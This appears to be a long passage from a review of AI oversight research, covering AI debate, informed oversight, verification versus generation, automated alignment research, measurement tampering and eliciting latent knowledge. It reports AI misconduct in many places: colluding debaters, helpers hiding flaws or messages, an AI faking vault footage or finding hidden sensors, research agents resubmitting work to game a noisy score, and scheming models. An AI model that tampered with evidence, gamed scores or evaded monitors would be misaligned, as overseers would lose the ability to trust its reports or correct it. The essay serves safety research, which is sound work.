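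In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique produced nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. At least on tasks like these, the gain seems to come more from an independent check of the answer than from the exchange of arguments.

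### Judges who defer

A judge who knows that an AI system is usually right may accept its answer without examining it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for this in an earlier experiment in which people and language models had seemed to do better together than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This can raise the average score, but on questions beyond the person's knowledge, their approval of the model's answer becomes an indicator that is always positive.

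They also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69%. People who also saw a short argument for each option reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 people judged GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and could check them online. Their confidence in the answers rose after this research, even when the answers were wrong. A list of questions to investigate, written by the same model, gave no overall advantage. Neither experiment tested a debate of several turns, and the models are old, but a judge's prior trust in the helper seems to persist even after fairly serious checking.

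*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a newer study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, separates accepting good advice from catching bad advice. It compared people with GPT-5-mini on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. For the questions on which the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from adopting correct suggestions, but someone overseeing the model mainly needs help with the incorrect ones.

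People could also add little, because they were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions in the whole test, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify these. Choosing between the human's and the model's answer according to confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone. Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into parts and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with some kinds of question but failed on questions about deception, presumably because the parts covered the subject of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

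### When both helpers fail together

A second helper adds safety only if its errors and interests differ from the first helper's. If Bob has the same blind spot as Alice, he will accept her mistake in good faith. If he gains nothing by exposing her, he may find the mistake and keep quiet.

It is hard to find two helpers that are equally capable but make different errors. Irving and colleagues want the debaters closely matched, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model for both. But two copies of a model are likely to misunderstand the same things, so in practice they might agree on a false answer, and the judge would hear no objection. The experiment by Carro and colleagues could not show how often this happens, because they always assigned one copy to defend the true statement.

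The same experiment does show the effect of shared errors among judges. When seven copies of one AI model discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Panels made up of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels.

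The rules of the game give the debaters different interests. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters were rewarded for appearing honest, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. A colluding Bob could raise only objections that Alice can answer. The judge could not tell this apart from a sound answer that an honest Bob had tried and failed to refute. As with the two printers, no indicator could then be both viable when Bob is honest and safe when he colludes.

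A designer can estimate how far the helpers' errors overlap by testing both on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues propose a similar test, before deployment, of whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. A designer can learn much less about the helpers' interests this way, because colluding helpers could pass the test. The zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to expose errors during training, but in the 2023 paper's scheme, no person judges the debates after training. The user then trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects, so safety depends on whether Bob still objects when no one rewards him for it.

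## Is checking a result easier than producing it?

A second helper that reports faults is useful only if confirming a fault is easier for the user than finding one. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, treats this as a case of the general principle that evaluating work is easier than generating it. Sports fans can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they couldn't build. A programmer who learns which line of a program goes wrong, and on which input, can confirm the bug much faster than they could find it by searching the whole program.

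Leike allows that checking a result is sometimes harder than producing it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is real. A listener at his talk pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since only the holder of a secret key can produce one but anyone can verify it. Whether checking is easier can therefore depend on the design of the task.

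Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this "verifier's law" and concludes that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results closely track quality and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

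As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. AI's success on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that nobody can turn into a benchmark. Wei also gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

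### What the P versus NP conjecture covers

Leike traces his principle to the conjecture in computer science that P and NP differ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, while NP requires only that "yes" answers have short proofs. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture. If they are right, some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly.

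A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. For a standard grid, the user checks that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. The time this takes grows slowly with the size of the grid, but every known method of solving can take exponentially long.

John Wentworth objects, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that this contrast depends on the choice of problems. By definition, NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The conjecture therefore implies only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. It gives no reason to expect that an arbitrary task will be easy to check.

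Even within NP, the guarantee covers only "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but no known method gives a short proof for every large puzzle that has none. Many claims a user would like to check are like the claim that a puzzle has no solution. For example, a helper can show that a program has a bug by giving one input that triggers it, but the claim that the program has no bugs is about every possible input.

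### A program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. This takes seconds, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But nobody can check the result in general, because no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose such a program H existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs that D halts, D runs forever, and if H outputs that D runs forever, D halts. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

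Several commenters on Wentworth's post thought the comparison unfair because the writer needs only one program that halts, while the checker has to handle all programs, including D. Many programs are easy to check. For example, a program with no loops and no functions that call themselves has to stop after its last line. An indicator that is positive only for programs of this kind would be safe with every helper. It would also be viable, because a helper can pass by writing one. It would miss many programs that do halt, but that doesn't matter to a user who just wants a program that halts.

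One commenter made the same argument with a pile of sand. Someone who wants a pile more than six inches tall can easily make one of twelve inches. If a helper delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, judging it would take a very precise instrument and a careful definition of "tall", but the user can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a helper asked for a program that halts might deliver one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The user can reject it and ask for a program that more obviously halts.

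The user can also ask for evidence along with the result. Suppose the task is to produce the product of two primes. A helper can multiply 101 by 103 and send 10,403. With primes of a thousand digits each, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, but no known method could recover the factors on today's computers. If the helper sends the primes as well, the user can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime. Similarly, a helper can support a mathematical claim with a proof that a computer can check.

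Another commenter noted that if a user knows how to solve a problem, checking a yes-or-no answer never has to take more work than producing it, because the user can solve the problem again. This doesn't hold when a task has many acceptable results. For example, if the helper is asked for a product of two primes, a user who makes its own will almost certainly get a different number and learn nothing about the helper's.

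### The adversary in the sand

Asking again works if the user can recognise a doubtful case. The reply to the sand-pile argument was that a hostile helper looks for results that don't seem doubtful. It would send a program that appears to halt for an obvious reason but never does because of a subtle trick, rather than one whose halting depends on an open question in mathematics. The check has to work for any input the helper might choose, which brings back the requirement that made the halting problem unsolvable.

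The commenter who had proposed the sand pile accepted that this is a real difficulty in areas such as software security, where an attacker can put all its effort into hiding one flaw while the defender has to examine everything. But he argued that a second helper could find the flaw and the user could then easily confirm it. He challenged the sceptics to produce a program with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with an explanation.

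The sceptic replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. This seems right for flaws that no one could ever recognise, but other flaws can be confirmed with enough time. As the challenger answered, one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

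The sceptic also cited jury trials, suggesting that their unreliability might show that ordinary people can't tell which lawyer has the better argument. Another commenter doubted this because jurors may instead misunderstand the legal standard or choose to ignore it. Trials also lack the decisive test that software allows, so they are poor evidence for either side.

A further objection limits what meeting the challenge would achieve, though it doesn't answer the challenge. If a user fixes every bug that a second helper reports, the reports will eventually stop. As in a debate, this silence may mean that no bugs remain, or that the second helper missed some or kept quiet about them. Being able to confirm reported bugs easily doesn't help the user tell which is true.

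### Refrigerators and office chairs

The same dispute extends to household goods, which everyone has experience buying. Wentworth thinks these goods often have flaws that buyers fail to notice. He argues that if checking were generally easy, far fewer easy improvements would remain unmade. One of his examples is a sore neck he got from sitting at a desk. He had been tilting his head to see a badly placed screen without noticing, and it took some investigation to connect the pain with the screen.

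One critic replied that he didn't much care whether his refrigerator had hidden flaws, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. A buyer can find out in a day whether a refrigerator keeps milk cold, and with a meter and perhaps a week, whether it wastes electricity. Both checks take far less work than building one. On this view, Wentworth had refuted the claim that checking is *easy*, while the principle is only that checking is *easier* than making the thing. Other commenters said they could tell whether a bottle leaks or a pepper grinder grinds, even though they couldn't make either one.

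Wentworth answered that nearly every product has some properties that are easy to check, and that buyers can safely leave those to someone else. But these easily checked properties rarely include every property that matters. A buyer can tell at once whether a chair holds their weight, but may not know for months how it affects their back.

Both points seem correct, but they apply to different decisions. The critic's comparison is right for a buyer who needs a refrigerator and must choose one even if every model has flaws. It is less useful when the buyer could go without. Someone deciding whether to install a new control system at a chemical plant can keep the old one, so they have no reason to accept the new system's hidden faults just because building it would be even harder than inspecting it.

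### When a cleverer checker cannot score the answer

A user can be more capable than the helper and still be unable to grade its work. This is the *informed oversight* problem. In the version described in *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a strong overseer estimates how good each of a weaker system's results is and rewards the system accordingly. The scheme works if the weaker system cannot predict where the estimates are wrong. If it can, it will earn more by producing results that the overseer overrates than by producing good ones. The overseer's superior intelligence doesn't rule this out, because the weaker system knows how it arrived at its result and the overseer may not.

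The clearest examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do use a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One such function, SHA-256, turns any string of bits into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the task is to output the result of applying SHA-256 to some string that begins with 111. The helper picks a string x, puts 111 in front of it, applies the function and sends the output. The user sees only 256 bits that look random. If x is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a user who tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. In practice the user has to give every output the same score, so the helper has no reason to do the task.

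Here the helper could make the result checkable by revealing x, which the user can confirm in one step. But jessicat reverses the task to rule this out. Now the helper must output a string that does *not* come from any short x with 111 in front. An honest helper can pick 256 bits at random and will almost certainly succeed. If "short" means at most 128 bits, fewer than one in 10³⁸ random strings would fail. Yet the helper can't prove its success by revealing anything. A dishonest helper could pick a short x, apply the function to it and send a string that looks equally random. As with the copying and the flipping printer, the user has no usable evidence to tell the honest result from the dishonest one.

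Other examples are closer to ordinary work. A helper might solve a large Sudoku that has many solutions and hand over only some of the numbers. To judge them, the user has to know whether they belong to a complete solution. The user can find complete solutions without the helper, but most will not match the helper's numbers, and a mismatch doesn't show that the helper was wrong. Another task might be to draw pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If the user can't detect hidden messages, the user has to reward pictures with and without them equally.

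Two remedies help in part. The user can require the helper to generate its string in a provably random way, but jessicat doubts that this would work for tasks very different from the string example. The user can also get the information it lacks by watching how the helper arrives at its result. This requires the user to understand something about the helper's inner workings, which is hard when the helper is a neural network.

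### Cheaper, affordable and safe

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether checking takes less work than doing the task, whether the user has the resources to check, and whether the check would catch a failure that the helper chose because it is hard to see.

| Task and check | Cheaper than doing the task? | Affordable? | Safe against a chosen failure? |
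|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a Sudoku; inspect every row, column and box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add two 900-digit numbers; add them again | No, about the same | Yes | Yes |
| Build a website; try out its features | Yes | Yes | No, a hidden back door would pass |
| Propose a diet; run a trial for several years | No | Seldom | Only for harms that the trial measures |
| Output a string not made from a short x; try every short x | No | No | Yes, if anyone could finish it |

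Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that takes as long to check as to do. A computer can easily do the sum twice, so it doesn't matter that checking saves no time. His example of a task that is much easier to check is building a website like Instagram, where a team may need years to write the code but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. However, a check can take thousands of times less work than the task and still be unsafe. A layperson can confirm that posting a photograph works, but trying every button won't reveal that the site sends passwords to a stranger.

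Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading the code. But someone has to prepare these first, and incorrect programs can pass a test suite that has gaps.

How reliable a check must be depends on what the user needs from it. The sceptic remarked that hardly anyone would dare to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. The defender replied that nobody would dare to write one under the same threat, and argued that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

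Occasional detection can be enough to deter a helper that responds to penalties. Suppose the helper gains G when its cheating succeeds and loses L when the user finds out, which happens one time in ten. It benefits from cheating on average only if 0.9 × G is greater than 0.1 × L, so a penalty more than nine times the gain is enough to deter it. But this assumes that the user can impose such a penalty, that the helper cares about it, and that the user can tolerate occasional undetected fraud. If the helper's first successful deception puts it beyond the user's reach, the user can't penalize it later, and the theory's definition of safety is meant to cover such cases too.

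### Research and other work without an agreed test

Leike claims that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce, including research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If he is right, people could let AI systems do much of this research and keep the easier job of judging it. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person with a good idea could not convince anyone else, and everyone would have to arrive at it independently.

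The argument is persuasive that checking a result takes less effort than producing it, but not that relying on the check is safe. Researchers usually learn from colleagues who are trying to be right, but Leike himself raises the objection that an AI system would have an incentive to produce proposals that look good and contain a fundamental flaw. He calls it a core difficulty to know which proposals people can judge reliably, even with AI help.

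Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how it came about. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still have good reason to trust it, for instance because respected physicists wrote it and were trying to get it right. Evidence about the process is often weaker for an AI system than for a human colleague, so the AI's work is harder to accept and its output needs closer examination.

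How strong a check can be depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes some work as "number go up", because a single measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Ordinary empirical science needs more judgement about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Further experiments can correct that judgement, and he thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, cannot be settled by experiments or formal proofs, so people can only think and argue about it, and their disagreements tend to persist. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good.

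Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, on which experts agree about what is correct, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People recognise a picture of a bus at a glance, even though nobody can easily define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers does not solve this, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

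Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light waves. Belief in it was widespread despite a lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their error because later results exposed it, but alignment researchers may not get that chance. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe and then deploy it, the first clear evidence of their mistake could be the harm the system does.

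This argument applies even if the helper isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a model's early research contains 100 errors and reviewers notice 90. If training on the reviewers' approval removes exactly those 90, the next batch will contain ten errors and the reviewers will find none. The research is much better, but the reviewers' approval no longer helps anyone find the remaining errors. Bowkis and colleagues add that a model may make mistakes unlike any a human would make, which reviewers will not think to look for.

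Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion when they are combined. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new model is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is not scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that it is falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may be worth no more than a single paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Each paper could still pass review, because the mistake is in treating them as independent.

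Bowkis and colleagues support their case with reasoning and examples, but don't measure how often such errors would survive review. Carlsmith's more hopeful plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, where experiments provide feedback, and to use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Much depends on how cleanly empirical work can be separated from conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine experiment involves many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to read a transcript. Carlsmith agrees that any overall case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, but he doubts that the early stages need major conceptual advances.

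### Two trials of AI researchers

Recent experiments have tested AI systems at both ends of this range. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 a problem whose results could be scored numerically. Each team of agents had to train a small language model to show less of one undesirable behaviour, such as deception, flattering agreement or giving in to harmful requests. The experiment covered ten behaviours, each measured with three to five public benchmarks.

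The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

Each benchmark was scored by the share of the gap to 100% that the model closed, so going from 40% to 70% counted as 0.5. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents and rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

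For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the gains extended beyond the tests the agents could optimise for. The number of tests mattered, because agents that used only one benchmark did not find methods that worked on others.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also exaggerated because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged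 method in the hope of a higher score. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They also warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. It has the same restriction, because it also used a fixed measure to compare methods.

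Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no such measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

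They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent tried a few signals for detecting a change in a model's data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed much the same weaknesses on that task.

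The agents also had AI reviewers, which were the closest thing in the study to an automatic indicator. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the human experts later named. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests models may be better at judging research than at doing it. But they acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, just as an indicator fixed at 0 is always safe. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

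Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous review would avoid these biases, but it can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors were probably better judges than these committees. However, they had spent months on the same question, so the study doesn't show that judging the answer takes little effort for someone who hasn't already done the work.

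### Measuring how well people can check

The papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were obviously weak, so they were a poor test of whether experts would catch a convincing paper with a wrong conclusion. Leike describes a way to test this directly, in which an experimenter inserts a subtle flaw into a real piece of work and shows each evaluator either the original or the altered version at random. Because the experimenter knows where the flaw is, they can measure how often evaluators find it and whether an AI assistant helps. In an earlier experiment, people found more flaws in summaries of texts when they could read a model's criticisms.

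A listener objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering without understanding what was wrong with the work. Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent, and added that flaws people insert deliberately may be unusually easy to find.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for whole bodies of research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would look for them with the help of other agents. This would measure the share of persuasive but mistaken research that goes undetected, a figure missing from both trials. The figure would apply only to errors that the first team's agent could devise, so a more capable helper might still devise others.

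## What if the helper can alter the evidence the check relies on?

When a helper acts in the world, the user often sees only camera footage, meter readings or test results, and the helper may be able to interfere with these. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *measurement tampering* for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a task appear to have succeeded when it hasn't. For example, an AI that runs a power plant could interfere with the electricity meters instead of generating electricity.

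### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard example of this problem. An AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and people see only camera footage. One part of the system, the *predictor*, has learned to predict what footage will follow from any sequence of actions. A planning program searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

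In one plan, a trapdoor stops the thief and the footage shows the diamond in its place. In another, the thief takes the diamond and the camera keeps showing a picture of it. People give both plans the same rating because they see the same footage. More ratings would not help, since every rating depends on the footage alone. If faking the footage is easier or more dependable than stopping a thief, the search for highly rated plans will tend to favour faking it.

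As with the copying and flipping printers, no indicator computed from this footage can be both safe and viable. But the predictor itself may be another source of evidence. To predict the footage accurately, it may have to infer that the thief gets in and what the camera will be pointing at afterwards. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report such facts, which it has inferred but people cannot see. However, the predictor may not have inferred everything that matters. If the footage will be the same whether or not the diamond is there, the predictor can predict it without determining whether the diamond is there.

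### Reporting the facts or reporting what people would believe

An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The trainers reward correct answers in simple cases that they fully understand.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's inferences into terms people understand. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. People are right about every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same rewards. They differ only in cases where people would be wrong. Those are the cases where the user needs the reporter, and the human simulator gives false reassurance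 in them.

ARC's researchers examined training methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would still produce a human simulator. In one round, according to a reader's summary posted under the prize announcement, a person operates the vault during training and tries to fool colleagues who are watching the footage. Because the operator knows the truth, the trainers can reward correct answers even when the colleagues are wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter may learn to simulate a cleverer viewer, one who sees through every trick a human operator can think of. Such a viewer could still miss a trick that only the AI can devise.

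Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, on the assumption that a reporter that simulates a person is more complicated than one that reports the facts. This assumption may not hold for an advanced predictor. According to *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, the core difficulty is learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a person's. If the predictor represents the world as billions of particles, finding the ones that make up the diamond may be harder than working out what a person would think. A penalty on computing time has the same weakness.

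The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a third idea: rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the footage.

The Alignment Research Center suspected that better training data would not solve the problem, and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. It treated one conceivable counterexample as enough to defeat a proposal, while acknowledging that such situations might never come up in practice. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these methods comes with a guarantee, but not that they would fail on a particular system.

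### Extra sensors and revealing experiments

Installing more sensors makes tampering harder, because the AI has to make all the readings agree. But if the trainers reward good readings on every sensor, they also reward any plan that fools every sensor. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to several suggestions from John Maxwell and others for avoiding this problem.

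One suggestion is to keep some sensors out of training. An AI whose reward depends only on the cameras gains nothing by faking the reading of a hidden weighing plate under the diamond, so the plate may reveal the theft. ARC objects that the AI may find the hidden sensor, or guess its location from what the designers have done before. A human simulator could then predict what a person would conclude from all the readings, including the hidden ones. Even if it isn't sure that a sensor exists, it can work out what the sensor would show and what a person would conclude from that.

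A trick aimed at the known sensors can also fool a hidden one by accident. A good counterfeit diamond looks real on every camera in the room, including any the AI doesn't know about. The more cameras the trainers use, the more likely it is that the easiest trick is one that works on any camera. The hidden sensor should therefore measure something quite different from the others.

Another suggestion is to train the predictor on sensors placed at random, then have it predict what many other sensors would show if they were installed. During training, however, every description it receives is of a real sensor. If the AI knows that a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a sign that the data is odd, and its prediction may be useless. Even a correct prediction could mislead, because if the AI would have found and tampered with the sensor, the correct prediction is the tampered reading.

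The user could also wait until the AI has acted and then ask a second AI to design an experiment that would reveal any tampering, such as building an X-ray machine to look into the vault. This fails if the tampering affects every instrument the user could use. It can also fail because the second AI might design an experiment that itself tampers with the evidence. The experiment could then produce alarming results even when nothing is wrong in the vault, so the user could not use those results to tell whether the first AI had tampered.

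A short alarming experiment can be an unreliable sign of tampering even if exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking the evidence from scratch. ARC gives an example in which tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A 200-step job then takes ten steps to expose, but a 3,100-step job takes 300. That is more than the 200 steps needed to carry out the smaller job in an untouched vault, so the vault with the most thorough tampering would look safer than one with none.

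The last suggestion relies on similarities between plans. A plan that tampers invisibly may be almost the same as one that tampers clumsily, so people who recognise the clumsy one could reject both. ARC's counterexample is a plan that tampers only if the AI follows it exactly. Any small change leads to no tampering at all, so people would have no clumsy version to learn from. If the trainers removed every kind of tampering that resembles a recognisable one, this kind would remain.

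Most of these counterexamples assume an AI far more capable than the people checking it. An extra sensor of a different kind could catch much of a weaker system's tampering. But the user would then be assuming that the AI is too weak to fool that sensor, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Holding back part of the goal

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* applies the idea of a hidden sensor to the goal itself. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. The post compares this with overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data in a way that doesn't extend to new data. Engineers detect overfitting by testing the model on data they kept out of training.

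To do the same with a goal, the user describes it in more ways than necessary and gives the planner only some of the descriptions. In one example, the planner's goal is for the user to have hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The user holds back several other conditions: the building's energy use stays normal, there are no loud noises, the number of expected visitors doesn't change, and the AI boils the water in the kitchen kettle. A plan that meets these conditions, even though the planner never aimed at them, probably isn't exploiting a gap in the stated goal.

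A held-out check works only if the plan wasn't selected for its ability to pass it. An AI that knows its plan will face a further test will look for a way to get past that test too. Even if the AI never sees the held-out conditions, the designers can optimise for them by rewriting the goal each time a plan fails and stopping when one passes.

Repeated use weakens the check even if the designers learn nothing from the failures. Suppose a team is building an AI to guard the vault and thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The table shows, with invented figures, what share of the team's possible designs would behave in each way.

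| | Guards the diamond | Tampers, and the hidden sensor shows it | Fools every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the problem is easy | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| If the problem is hard | 1% | 90% | 9% |

If the first design passes the hidden check, there is a 90% chance that it guards the diamond. If the first design fails and the second passes, the chance is 54%. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is 19%. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and if it is, nine out of ten designs that pass do so by fooling every sensor. The team would learn more by rethinking its whole approach after the first failure than by trying variations until one passes.

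The post also suggests a way to deal with a planner that knows about the check. The AI's goal would be "achieve the task if the task is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down". To find out whether the task is correctly specified, the AI works out what plan it would make if it cared only about the task, then tests that plan against the held-out conditions. The simulated planner must not know about the test, and the AI must treat the result as a fact to discover, like a fact about the past, rather than something to influence. According to the post, building such a belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

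As a fallback, the AI could value shutting down more than doing the task. If it did rig the test, it would then rig it in favour of shutting down, which would be harmless. But an AI that always shut down would never do any work, so it would be about as useless as an indicator fixed at 0.

### Good readings for an unusual reason

The remedies so far look for additional evidence outside the AI. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for it inside, by asking why the AI predicts a good reading. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the method in three steps:

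1. Collect trusted cases in which the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is there.
2. Find an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations lead to that footage.
3. When the predictor expects good footage in a new case, test whether the same explanation applies, and flag the case if it doesn't.

In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. A predictor that models both events should predict the same footage through different internal computations. The user only has to know that the usual explanation no longer holds, not what the thief did.

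Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, but here the user flags an unusual way of processing an input, even if the input looks normal. ARC suggests practising on simpler distinctions in language models. For example, a model writing a story may have a character answer a question wrongly because the model can't answer it correctly, or because it has inferred that the character wouldn't know the answer. A detector given only examples of the first cause should flag cases of the second.

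The plan depends on tools that did not exist when ARC proposed it. The researchers had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and they thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for a large model's behaviour would be impossible.

Even a working detector can raise false alarms when the world changes harmlessly. Suppose a guard moves the diamond to a new stand and replaces an old camera. The diamond is safe and the footage shows it, but the predictor may compute that result in a way that never occurred in the trusted cases. The detector would then flag the case and miss a success. A looser definition of "the same explanation" would avoid some of these alarms, but the detector might then miss some kinds of tampering.

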